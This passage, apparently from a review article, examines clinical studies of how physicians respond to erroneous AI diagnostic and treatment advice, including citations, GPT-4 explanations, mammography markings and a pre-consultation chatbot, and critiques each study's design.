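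Physicians reasonably treated the citations as evidence, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% on the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same subject.

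The citations may not have caused all of the difference. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the citations more generously. The percentage of right answers that physicians kept despite citations that seemed to support CORA also comes from only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

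### Explanations from a language model

A system's output can also include a written explanation of its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats, and the researchers left its errors unchanged.

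| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (p = 0.150) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with brief reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | +2.5 points (p = 0.446) |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

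The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot errors. This conclusion fits the comparison with the ranked list but not the comparison with a single diagnosis. Radiologists repeated about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they could read GPT-4's reasoning, and 25 to 31% when they had little or nothing to check.

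GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so that group had better advice to follow. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists scored 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, compared with 78% without AI. Judging by the percentages, this comparison probably included only eight cases, so it could have missed a real difference.

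The high figures for the ranked list should also be read with caution, because the errors in one format may have been more believable than those in another. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, gave a wrong single diagnosis in five, and reached a wrong conclusion after step-by-step reasoning in four. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes physicians less likely to consider diagnoses that aren't on it. That can't fully explain the high figures, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases.

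When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis, these radiologists repeated a smaller share of the errors than the radiologists in the 2021 study accepted. Nobody had checked whether GPT-4's errors were plausible, and the radiologists had to type a diagnosis in every case, not only when they rejected the advice.

### Errors that physicians would have made anyway

A radiologist who gives the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but physicians saw its suggestions in only about half of the consultations.

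When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians put the same diagnosis first 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. Physicians would therefore have made more than two thirds of those errors without seeing it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The overlap may be large partly because the assistant's only input was what was said aloud. If a physician failed to ask about a crucial symptom, both the physician and the assistant would have lacked that information.

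The assistant helped overall. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% of those without it. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the benefit may differ in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Bad advice that physicians improved

In the sepsis experiment, the AI's advice was often poor, yet physicians did not make significantly worse decisions with it than without it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports that the system's recommendations looked better than clinicians' actual decisions in a test on the records of 6,928 patients, but not in the more complex cases. The researchers then chose six complex cases for the experiment, and five specialists had rated every possible treatment for each without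 seeing the AI's advice.

| What physicians saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Bad advice affected physicians' choices. They chose the system's recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, physicians chose that treatment 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

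The physicians were protected from poor advice because they could follow a recommendation in part. Each treatment combined an amount of fluid with a number of drugs to raise blood pressure. When a single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluid but changing the drugs. These neighbouring plans were far more likely to be among the best than plans further away. Physicians may also have thought harder when the AI disagreed with them. One wrote of feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

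Physicians usually have less room to compromise when the advice is a wrong diagnosis. No diagnosis lies halfway between a pneumothorax and a lung nodule, so a small adjustment can't correct one to the other. But a study that scores only whether physicians followed the advice, as the 2021 experiment did, will miss partial acceptance where it is possible.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

The largest measured loss comes from a mammography study. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers chose cases so that 14 mammograms showed cancers the AI had missed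 and another 14 had false alarms.

On the 14 missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar drop with their simulated AI.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged when they used AI, and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

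In both sets of cases, readers found fewer mammograms suspicious when they had AI. They may have taken the absence of a mark, or a low score, as a sign that nothing was wrong. But the session with AI always came second, so they could have become more reluctant to recall patients for some other reason. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

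The eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less. On the missed cancers, they looked at 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference (p = 0.03). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), an account of the full paper, quotes the researchers as saying that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling because an unmarked cancer and an unmarked normal mammogram give the reader the same signal. The test set included only six normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, probably too few to show whether readers searched those less carefully too.

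The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, so these results do not show that it makes screening worse overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. With AI, they also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That saves effort when the AI marks the right place, but it could explain why radiologists overlook cancers that the AI misses.

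### A chatbot that left no trace in physicians' notes

The main evidence against widespread copying comes from a randomised trial in two busy Chinese hospitals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two thirds of the patients described their problem to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds before the consultation.

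Tao and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. It scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because about two thirds of the notes came from the chatbot groups, tossing a coin would have scored almost the same. They also found no significant differences in any of five parts of the notes, including diagnoses and treatments.

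This is good evidence that specialists did not copy the reports wholesale. However, the researchers had shown each report on the patient's phone so that specialists could not paste it into their notes. A specialist could still adopt the chatbot's diagnosis and write it up in the usual way.

The comparison could easily miss reliance on wrong advice. If 5% of the reports gave a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted half of those, about 14 of the 576 notes from the chatbot groups would be affected, spread over 24 specialties, and the program would have little chance of detecting them. For diagnoses, the separate comparison only counted how many each note contained, so it would not detect a specialist writing "bronchitis" instead of "pneumonia" because of the chatbot.

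Other results suggest that specialists did use the reports. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with the report in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. But specialists would often have reached the same diagnosis alone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot influenced them. To measure its influence, researchers could generate reports for all patients, hide some from the specialists, and check whether the specialists agreed with wrong reports more often when they could see them.

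### How the harms compare

None of these studies of real AI systems gave physicians the same advice under a human label. The "PreA-human" group in the chatbot trial was so named because staff helped patients use the chatbot, not because the advice was labelled as human. The studies therefore do not show how much of the harm came from physicians believing that the advice was from an AI.

The table lists these results alongside those for mislabelled human advice and other simulated AI. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems by danger.

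| Study | Where the errors came from | Result | Measured against an unaided baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | Written by the research team, under AI and human labels | Radiologists accepted about 50% of wrong diagnoses, other physicians about 62% | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Chosen by a radiologist for a simulated AI | Missed cancers rose from 2.7% to as much as 33.0% | Yes |
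| Dratsch and colleagues | Planned by the researchers for a simulated AI | Correct ratings were 20–46% with wrong suggestions and 80–82% with right ones | No |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Planted in ChatGPT's advice | Scores were 14.0 points lower when half the advice was wrong | No, against error-free advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | The model's own | Physicians gave up 35% of their right answers after wrong advice | Yes, their own first answers |
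| Spitzer and colleagues | The model's own | Radiologists repeated 25–31% of wrong single diagnoses and 63–80% of those at the top of a list | Yes for overall accuracy, but not for these figures |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The assistant's own | Agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 38.8% to 55.8%, possibly by chance | Yes |
| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* | The system's own, in cases chosen for their complexity | No significant change in the quality of decisions | Yes |
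| Taib and colleagues | The system's own, in a set with many errors | Detection of cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39% | Yes, but the unaided reading always came first |
| Tao and colleagues | The chatbot's own, not analysed separately | No detectable difference in physicians' notes | Yes, but not for wrong advice |
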